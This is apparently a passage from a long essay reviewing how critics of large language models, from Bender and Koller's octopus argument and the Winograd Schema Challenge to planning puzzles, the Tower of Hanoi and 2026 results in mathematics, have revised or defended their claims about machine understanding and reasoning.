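In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) explicitly conceded that the models could handle grammar. They explained their remaining doubts by distinguishing formal competence (a language's rules) from functional competence (its use). Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, which they group into formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning.

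They thought the models had largely mastered the formal part, at least in English. Models accept "a beautiful five days in Austin" although "a days" is wrong. They also show some sensitivity to the pattern in "Surprising though I know it may be", which occurred only 58 times in a corpus of 7 billion sentences. But models that recognised the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" did not reliably infer from it that the semantics was better when told that the syntax was better.

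The case for separating the two abilities comes from studies of the brain. One network of areas responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia can keep their speech while forgetting that pumpkins are orange. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that fluent writing is poor evidence of thought. They also argue, against critics, that a model's mistakes in arithmetic are equally poor evidence that it has not learned language.

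Mahowald and colleagues had a reason for the distinction that did not depend on what machines could do. Most of the brain research was older than the fluent models. Studies separating language from arithmetic and logic appeared in 2011 and 2012, and Evelina Fedorenko, a co-author, reviewed the evidence on aphasia in 2016, three years before GPT-2. Still, Mahowald and colleagues drew the distinction in these terms only after models had become fluent, which might look like a way of setting aside an unwelcome success. They also wrote that it was tempting to "move the goalposts" and overlook what the models had achieved.

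*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to the distinction on the grounds that two abilities may use different parts of an adult brain without having developed separately in the child. It is also unclear whether the division exists inside the models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares the parts that five models use for different tasks. The parts used for formal and functional tasks overlapped little, but the parts used for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another. The models therefore had nothing that clearly corresponded to the brain's single language network.

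Mahowald and colleagues doubted that word prediction alone would produce functional competence, though they never said it was out of reach for systems trained on language. They guessed that models would need or benefit from separate mechanisms for language and thought, which is still an open question. Their examples of failure soon became outdated, since models can now prove previously unproven theorems and no longer struggle to multiply large numbers.

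### The octopus argument

Before 2023, other critics had already distinguished the models' command of form from something deeper. *Large Language Models* (2023) finds similar contrasts in 2020 work by Bisk and colleagues and by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute over form and meaning to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, the year before OpenAI announced GPT-2. So at least some critics were asking about meaning before the models wrote fluently.

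Bender and Koller (2020) made the strongest claim in *Climbing towards NLU*, where they argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things people intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression e means recovering the intention i behind it. "Open the window", for example, is about a window, which is outside language. Because text contains only the expressions, without the intentions or the windows, Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it provides enough information to learn the relation.

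Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O can handle small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, O does not know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so O says that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, and according to Bender and Koller it would fail the Turing test here.

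The story makes an argument about what text contains and a prediction about what a machine trained on text will be unable to do. The prediction has failed. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Any leading chatbot of 2026 gives sensible advice about bears and sticks, and can comment usefully on the catapult. Bender and Koller also expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, but GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. They could fairly reply that five minutes of conversation is not a very sensitive test, though their own bear test consisted of one question.

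The argument in principle is harder to assess. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Current systems also learn from images and from rewards for successful actions, so the argument does not strictly apply to them. Bender and Koller also accepted that language models might become important components of a machine that does understand. So even if current systems understand, they do not refute the argument, but the argument is also of little use in judging them.

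Some philosophers and computer scientists reject it even for models trained only on text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. People understand the word "postulate" without ever pointing at one, and a model could learn such relations from text. Many philosophers also think that someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to the man. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since those words come from people in the chain. This argument may establish that O's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but it doesn't show that O knows what to do with one.

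Kenneth Li and colleagues provided more direct evidence when they trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So predicting form can lead a system to represent the situation that produced the form. Bender and Koller could still answer that nothing in the training data links the network's squares to a wooden board rather than to some other system with the same structure. Text alone does have that limit, but it is much smaller than the octopus story suggests, because a system with the right structure can still give A good advice.

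Bender has kept the same position since 2020, so she has not moved the goalposts. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts language models among "synthetic media generating machines" and argues that the products people call AI are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. That was a fair description of chess programs and face recognition, but it fits the general-purpose models of 2026 as poorly as Pinker's expectation of ever better gadgets does. She does not mention that newer language models can handle the bear attack in the octopus thought experiment.

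### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Other critics tried to measure understanding with a test. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an improvement on the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which Marcus co-wrote, describes what became of the challenge. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators.

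A schema is such a pair of sentences, and Levesque's rules excluded any pair that a program could solve by shallow means. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a fast racecar and a slow school bus is also too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The examiner shows the machine only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it should score 50%. People should find the answers so obvious that they hardly notice the ambiguity.

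The designers thought that only common sense could produce a high score. In the best-known schema, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or, in the other version, too small. To tell which object "it" refers to, a reader apparently has to know that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small. Other schemas depended on knowledge of gratitude, lines of sight, or how people behave at parties. Davis wrote most of them by hand in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and 273 sentences became the standard set.

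| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entrants in the only competition | 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems |
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57% |
| Early 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 73% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on a large set of similar sentences | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88% |
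| For comparison | People, on about half of the schemas | 92% |

WinoGrande, the large set of sentences used to train RoBERTa, was also meant to be a harder challenge. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and a program then removed those whose answers could be guessed from word associations. The best score rose from 79% in 2019 to 91% in 2021, compared with 94% for people.

Kocijan and colleagues concede that the challenge has "largely been overcome" and that they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to as well. The designers had also assumed that anyone could easily check whether a schema obeyed the rules, but 37 of the 273 sentences turned out to be solvable by simple word associations. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately measure common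 sense. They first published this in January 2022. Marcus did not mention it when he answered Alexander five months later.

They had no new test ready but suggested that future tests ask for free-form answers about long documents, or have a machine carry out an unfamiliar task from spoken or written instructions. Both are reasonable successors to a multiple-choice test, and researchers had suggested asking for explanations as early as 2013, well before any machine succeeded. This is one of the clearest cases of refinement in the dispute. The leading models of 2026 routinely do what the suggested tests require.

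Kocijan and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the models had passed without much common sense. They rely partly on work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that scores fell sharply after they tightened the marking and removed flaws in the data. But as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, that work tested systems trained specifically on such problems. GPT-3 had no such training. Its developers reported that nearly half of the schemas had leaked into its training text, but it scored only about 3 points lower on the rest. The better evidence was that models which chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for that choice, though this has not held for their successors.

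### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had warned Davis about the challenge in a February 2011 email, expecting engineers to invent "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of puzzle without getting any closer to understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say that events proved him right. He was right that machines would pass the test without settling the question of understanding. But GPT-3 did well on the schemas as a by-product of learning to predict text in general, which is nearly the opposite of the specialized pronoun-solving techniques he had feared.

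Hofstadter was still unimpressed in June 2022, when he described in *The Economist* some questions he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because, he argued, it did not know that it did not know. Within days, a LessWrong user told GPT-3 to answer nonsensical questions with "yo be real", and it gave that reply to Hofstadter's questions while answering sensible ones normally. GPT-3 could evidently distinguish nonsensical questions from sensible ones, but it did not flag the nonsense unless prompted to. That is a serious fault in a source of information, but it differs from the lack of awareness Hofstadter had diagnosed.

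A year later, after GPT-4, Hofstadter conceded more than most critics have in public. He said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing. He had thought that machines were perhaps hundreds of years from rivalling human intelligence, and he now feared that they might soon far surpass it. He still found faults in the models' writing. In *The Atlantic* that July, he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his name about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, calling it vague and nothing like his own style. But he no longer treated such faults as evidence that the approach was hopeless.

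### What linguists still dispute

In May 2022, Marcus in effect took up nostalgebraist's question in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. He granted that GPT-3 wrote "remarkably fluent sentences" but denied that people could learn much about human language from it. A good theory should explain why all human languages share certain features. For instance, many languages form questions by moving a phrase, but none does it by reversing the order of the words. GPT-3 learned programming languages as easily as English, so Marcus thought it could not explain what is special about English. He quoted Chomsky as saying that the model would work just as well on "impossible languages", which no child could learn.

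Chomsky had asked for this kind of explanation since the 1960s, long before language models became fluent. His demand also led to a testable prediction that the models would learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled words and others with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, which is evidence against Chomsky's claim. But in 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and more alterations, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. The question is still open, though both sides roughly agree on what would answer it.

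A related objection compares language models to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy could match almost any movement in the sky by adding more circles, so his success was little evidence of how planets move. If a neural network can likewise approximate any pattern, its ability to approximate English is unsurprising. Futrell and Mahowald reply that how a network generalises is still informative. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition had argued that children can learn a grammar only because they are born unable to consider most of the alternatives. Machine learning textbooks similarly warned that a model with too much freedom would memorise its examples. Yet very large networks, which could memorise all their examples, often generalise better than smaller ones. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a learner can be free to consider any grammar as long as it prefers simple ones. This removes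 one of the main reasons for thinking that children couldn't learn that way, but it doesn't show that they do, and children learn from far less text.

Linguists also disagree about how much complex grammar the models have learned, and they have thoroughly tested few languages besides English. Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They think the models have learned real grammatical structure, but they reject the view, common among engineers, that this success has made linguistic theory useless.

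The critics in this part of the dispute differ widely in how far they concede the old result. Mahowald and colleagues conceded that models could handle grammar before asking for anything else, and Davis and Marcus helped to write the paper declaring the Winograd test defeated. Pinker made an admission about large networks in 2022 but did not mention grammatical agreement. Chomsky has conceded the least. His question about why languages are the way they are is a good one and predates the models, but he also said that statistical models could not separate grammatical from ungrammatical nonsense, and in 2022 he was still saying that GPT-3's only achievement was to use up a lot of California's energy.

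## Reasoning in puzzles, planning and mathematics

nostalgebraist's 2021 forecast that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning drew mostly on the experience of using them. Other critics designed experiments. They suspected that a model solves a reasoning problem by matching it to similar problems in its training data. If so, it should do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones with the same logic, and an experimenter can check this by changing a problem's wording or size without changing how to solve it. Experiments on planning, school arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi became the usual evidence that language models cannot reason. By the end of 2026, anyone who relied on that evidence also had to explain how models were proving theorems that no person had proved.

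### Planning with blocks

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University began testing language models on planning in 2022. Their main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle that AI researchers had used for decades. The model is given a few blocks on a table, some in stacks, and has to list the moves that produce a requested arrangement. Each move shifts one block, which must have nothing on top of it. The 600 problems had three to five blocks each. A program checked every plan, so any plan that worked counted as correct.

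GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of block-stacking planning problems in 2023. Researchers gave one of the problems to 50 people, and 39 found a working plan. The researchers then disguised the problems by renaming the actions. Picking up a block became "attack", putting it down became "succumb", and the instructions explained the rules entirely in the new vocabulary. The logic was identical, and a conventional planning program, Fast Downward, does equally well on both versions because its search does not depend on what the names mean. GPT-4's score fell to 4%. Kambhampati concluded that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they recall something close to a plan they have seen rather than working one out.

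| System | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 63% | Under 5% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 100% | 100% |

Llama's scores fit the retrieval theory very well, because the better model had improved only on problems in the familiar wording. Those of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, do not fit it. The disguised problems had been public for over a year, so Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the words with random strings of letters. o1-preview still solved 37% of these problems, although nobody had written plans in those strings for it to retrieve.

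The researchers called the result "a quantum improvement" and then tested the model's limits. On problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview solved only 24%. Given 100 unsolvable problems, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable but confidently produced an impossible plan for 54. This is a good example of refinement, since the researchers conceded the improvement and found new failures using the same puzzle and the same checker.

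Planning performance improved again within about a year. In late 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on harder problems from planning competitions. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered its score, but by less than it had lowered the scores of older models. The claim that language models can't plan was fair for GPT-4 but out of date about eighteen months later. Kambhampati can answer that o1 is a new kind of system, but that defence works only if reasoning models don't count as scaled language models.

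### School arithmetic with new details

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same idea to arithmetic in October 2024. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. The best models already scored about 95% on it, perhaps partly because the questions had leaked into their training data. To create GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers.

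Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Some small ones lost eight or nine points, but GPT-4o averaged about 95% on both the old and new versions. Scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, which the Apple team treated as a sign of fragile reasoning. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so it would often score 76 on one set and 84 on another with no change in ability. They also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. This half of the experiment is evidence of some contamination in small models but very little in the best ones.

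The other half is harder to dismiss. Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 32 points and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by 66. Even o1-preview lost 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

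Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed, and the models had clearly picked up the bad habit of using every number they were given. Children pick up the same habit. Katherine Merseth wrote in 1993 about a question that gives the number of sheep and dogs in a flock and asks how old the shepherd is. About three in four schoolchildren answered with a number. Teachers conclude that the children have learned to do sums without thinking about the story, not that they cannot reason. The same conclusion fits the models of 2024, and it is a serious criticism of systems that people were already using for practical calculations. It also fits the smaller drop in accuracy for o1-preview, which had been trained to check its work at greater length.

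### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next paper on the subject, *The Illusion of Thinking*, appeared in June 2025 and caused a much larger argument. Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make harder in steps without changing the rules. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks, largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

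To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and in general M(n) = 2^n − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without making the method harder to understand.

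The Apple team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reliably solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but could not solve one with ten disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to reason for less time, although they had not used up their token allowance. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Marcus called the paper a knockout blow for language models.

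The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude, which he listed as an author, and argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers. The first version greatly overestimated how much space they needed. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus complains, with some justification, that hundreds of thousands of people circulated an error-ridden joke as a refutation. A better calculation, shown in the table, partly supports each side. It assumes that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

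| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,300 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 330,000 | Practically zero |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10 million | Practically zero |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens. The Apple team included towers of 15 and 20 disks, which were impossible to finish within that limit, so failures on them are not evidence about reasoning. But a model could write out all the moves for ten disks twice, once while thinking and once in its answer, and still have most of its tokens left. Small errors explain more of the failures at that size. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will fail a ten-disk tower about two times in three, even if it understands the puzzle. That error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, however, because Claude's first mistake at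 ten disks typically came after only about a hundred moves.

Lawsen was right about another puzzle, the river-crossing task, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team counted the models' answers as failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-ran the river-crossing task and the Tower of Hanoi in July 2025. The models handled river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable cases. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work through it in stages.

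Lawsen had also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for a tower of 15 disks, and they wrote it without difficulty. Marcus sees this as support for his view that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms. It also counts against the idea that the models had no grasp of the puzzle, because writing the program requires knowing the general method, not just remembering the moves for five or six disks. The models could not carry out a very long routine without making mistakes. People are bad at this too, although a patient person with real disks and the right rule could probably finish.

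In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model that does no long reasoning, to complete a 20-disk tower in 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each request gave the model the current position and the rule and asked only for the next move. They repeated each request until one answer was several votes ahead of the others, so that correct answers would outvote an occasional mistake. People designed the procedure and supplied the rule, so the result doesn't show that the model can plan. But because a weaker model completed a large tower this way, it is strong evidence that the failures Apple found came from small errors adding up over a long run, rather than from models lacking some ability that large towers require.

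Marcus regards the replies to Apple as weak, and in 2026 he cited a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University as vindication. The study tested models that control a robot using camera images and instructions. On a version of the puzzle with three blocks, the best model succeeded 34% of the time, and no model succeeded with four. A hybrid with a built-in symbolic planner scored 95% and 78%, though Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built specifically for the task. The result is useful to people who build robots, but it adds little to the dispute about language models, because those models easily solved towers of three and four disks in Apple's own experiment.

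### From the olympiad to open problems

Mathematics tests reasoning in a way that puzzles don't, because a model can't retrieve the proof of an unproved theorem. For a long time it also seemed to provide the critics' strongest evidence. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six proof problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad just after the contest, and only one model scored above 5%.

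Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Critics could still say that olympiad problems have known solutions and a recognisable style. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models were at about the level of a contest problem (quoted in Alberto, 2026), but that judgement was out of date four months later.

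| Date in 2026 | Result | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture (1946) | An internal OpenAI model |
| 10 July | Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, about 50 years old | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model, in about an hour |
| 20 July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, 87 years old | Claude Fable |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | An internal OpenAI model |
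| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | An internal OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (1859) | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows very slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that none could do substantially better. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the result as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

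Marcus was less impressed, and in May he attributed the result largely to patient exploration of parts of the problem that most mathematicians would find too exhausting. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians whose comments OpenAI published with the proof, thought that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Her comment reasonably suggests that the problem was easier than its age implied. But most mathematicians believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it, so choosing to look for a counterexample was part of the achievement.

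### The August essay and the October results

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published in August on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, generalized such reservations. It divided AI's results in mathematics into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for instance, was hard to find but quick to check. The unit distance result used algebraic number theory, and an expert in that field would probably have succeeded but had no particular reason to try. Nobody had yet seen an AI build a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

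The essay was careful to count unexpected connections between subjects as a form of creativity, and it included a guess that AI would become capable of deeper novelty "sooner rather than later". But the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples was already a doubtful explanation. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had studied the Jacobian counterexample and thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found it, according to Alberto.

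Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, the company counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples settled 78 of the 372, or 21%. The average result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing on the company's professional service, which rules out a search by thousands of agents.

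Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, a total that lists of successes usually omit. The model produced results on roughly 9% of them. Alexander's critics had complained that he re-ran only GPT-3's failures, and a count of solved problems has the opposite bias because it omits the failures. But 9% of a list of major open problems is far more than any mathematician could manage, and a system that only retrieved known proofs would have solved none.

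djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided the bias by starting from a list of problems and not from a list of results. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked what had happened to each. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. AI was therefore no more dependent on counterexamples than people are.

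The other half of the August description, that AI recombines known techniques, has held up better, but it is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Roman Sauer, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), described a trick of his own that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model had used it in two very different problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. Critics who would call it creative when Sauer applies an old idea somewhere unexpected need a reason not to say the same of a model.

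### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of interest of the zeta function lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by roughly √x at most. The October results included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the difference to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, the first limit is about 100 million and the second about 100 trillion. The October theorem was therefore much weaker than the hypothesis, but it was the first to exclude zeros from a whole strip. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through the proof by 19 October.

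By August, Claude had tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis. According to Anthropic, it had still raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

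*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how others verified the proof. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check in any such proof. The theorem as written in Lean has to mean what mathematicians mean by it, Lean has to accept the code without errors, the code has to establish that theorem and not a different one, and it must not take advantage of a bug in Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, ran the corresponding checks with several independently written programs and confirmed the proof the next day.

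Few people had expected this so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that Metaculus's central estimate for a solution was 2035 just days before, and that Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Häggström also notes that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

After each earlier result, a sceptic of AI reasoning could say that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the proof rules out this reply, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A critic can still say that the problem turned out to be easier than it looked, but one who says so only after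 the proof is relying on the AI's result to judge its difficulty.

### Marcus's answer to the proof

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, then gave reasons not to draw large conclusions from it.

He pointed out that a brilliant mathematician had guided Claude over several months, and he doubted that current AI could have done it alone. Claude's failed attempt in the summer gives that doubt some support, but the objection is less convincing as a claim about what models can do in general. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so the models needed almost no guidance on hundreds of other open problems.

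Marcus also stressed that Claude relied on Lean, which he described as a special-purpose symbolic system, and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics formalised by people over many years. Both were clearly important, because Lean immediately flags wrong steps and Mathlib means a model need not prove everything from scratch. But Lean mainly checks proofs, and most of the difficulty lay in choosing which of countless possible arguments to try, which Lean does not do. The olympiad models had already written correct proofs without Lean. Whether such tools make Claude a hybrid of the kind Marcus has long recommended is a separate question.

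His comparison with Deep Blue, an "absolutely amazing use of brute force" that did not generalise, is useful only as a warning that success in one field need not carry over to others. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general language model that also writes software and essays, and Tao's first impression was that the proof drew on large parts of modern number theory and geometry.

Marcus correctly predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, but he badly underestimated how far progress there would go. His post mentions the prediction but leaves out his complaint, from the same year, that hoping for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was misleading.

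He added that the result might not be very useful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had already acknowledged that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some to emerge once people understood the ideas. Usefulness is a poor test of reasoning, since most theorems mathematicians prove have no practical use.

### What the models have not been shown to do

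Three narrower objections remained after the autumn, with differing amounts of evidence. The claim that models do not pose good questions has the most direct support, partly because it came from inside OpenAI. In August the researcher Noam Brown said that Astra, the model behind that month's results, was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. People posed all the problems in the table above. djbinder's count can't test the claim, because it starts with questions that people had already thought worth asking. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, such as having mathematicians judge conjectures without knowing whether a person or a model proposed them.

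The evidence on whether models can build theories is more mixed. The October theorem about the zeta function introduced a new sieve (a method of filtering whole numbers), but according to the paper, its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. Another October result proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. So it is no longer true that models only recombine what they have read, although inventing a construction is a much smaller achievement than building a theory.

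The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may settle the matter. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If he was right, the proof contains one or the other. But a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two days after the proof's release, Marcus remarked correctly that nobody had yet found new concepts in it, but nobody had had time to look. Aaronson expects that people will need years to extract the ideas (2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

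The last objection is that models reason well only where something can check their answers. Developers can reward a model for every correct proof, but they have no equally dependable way to reward a wise business plan. Mathematics allows a rough comparison of checked and unchecked reasoning, because only 42% of the October problems came with complete Lean proofs. Aaronson observed in November that several AI results without a Lean certificate had been retracted, but none with one. In the first four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Models evidently make more mistakes when nothing checks them, but the numbers so far are small and don't suggest that unchecked reasoning is worthless.

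There is also some evidence against the objection. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft was in ordinary mathematical prose, so the models could not simply run it through Lean. But one definite error is enough to show that a mathematical argument fails, whereas in law or medicine people may disagree about whether a conclusion follows. Neither the Riemann proof nor the October results test that kind of reasoning.

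### Three claims about reasoning

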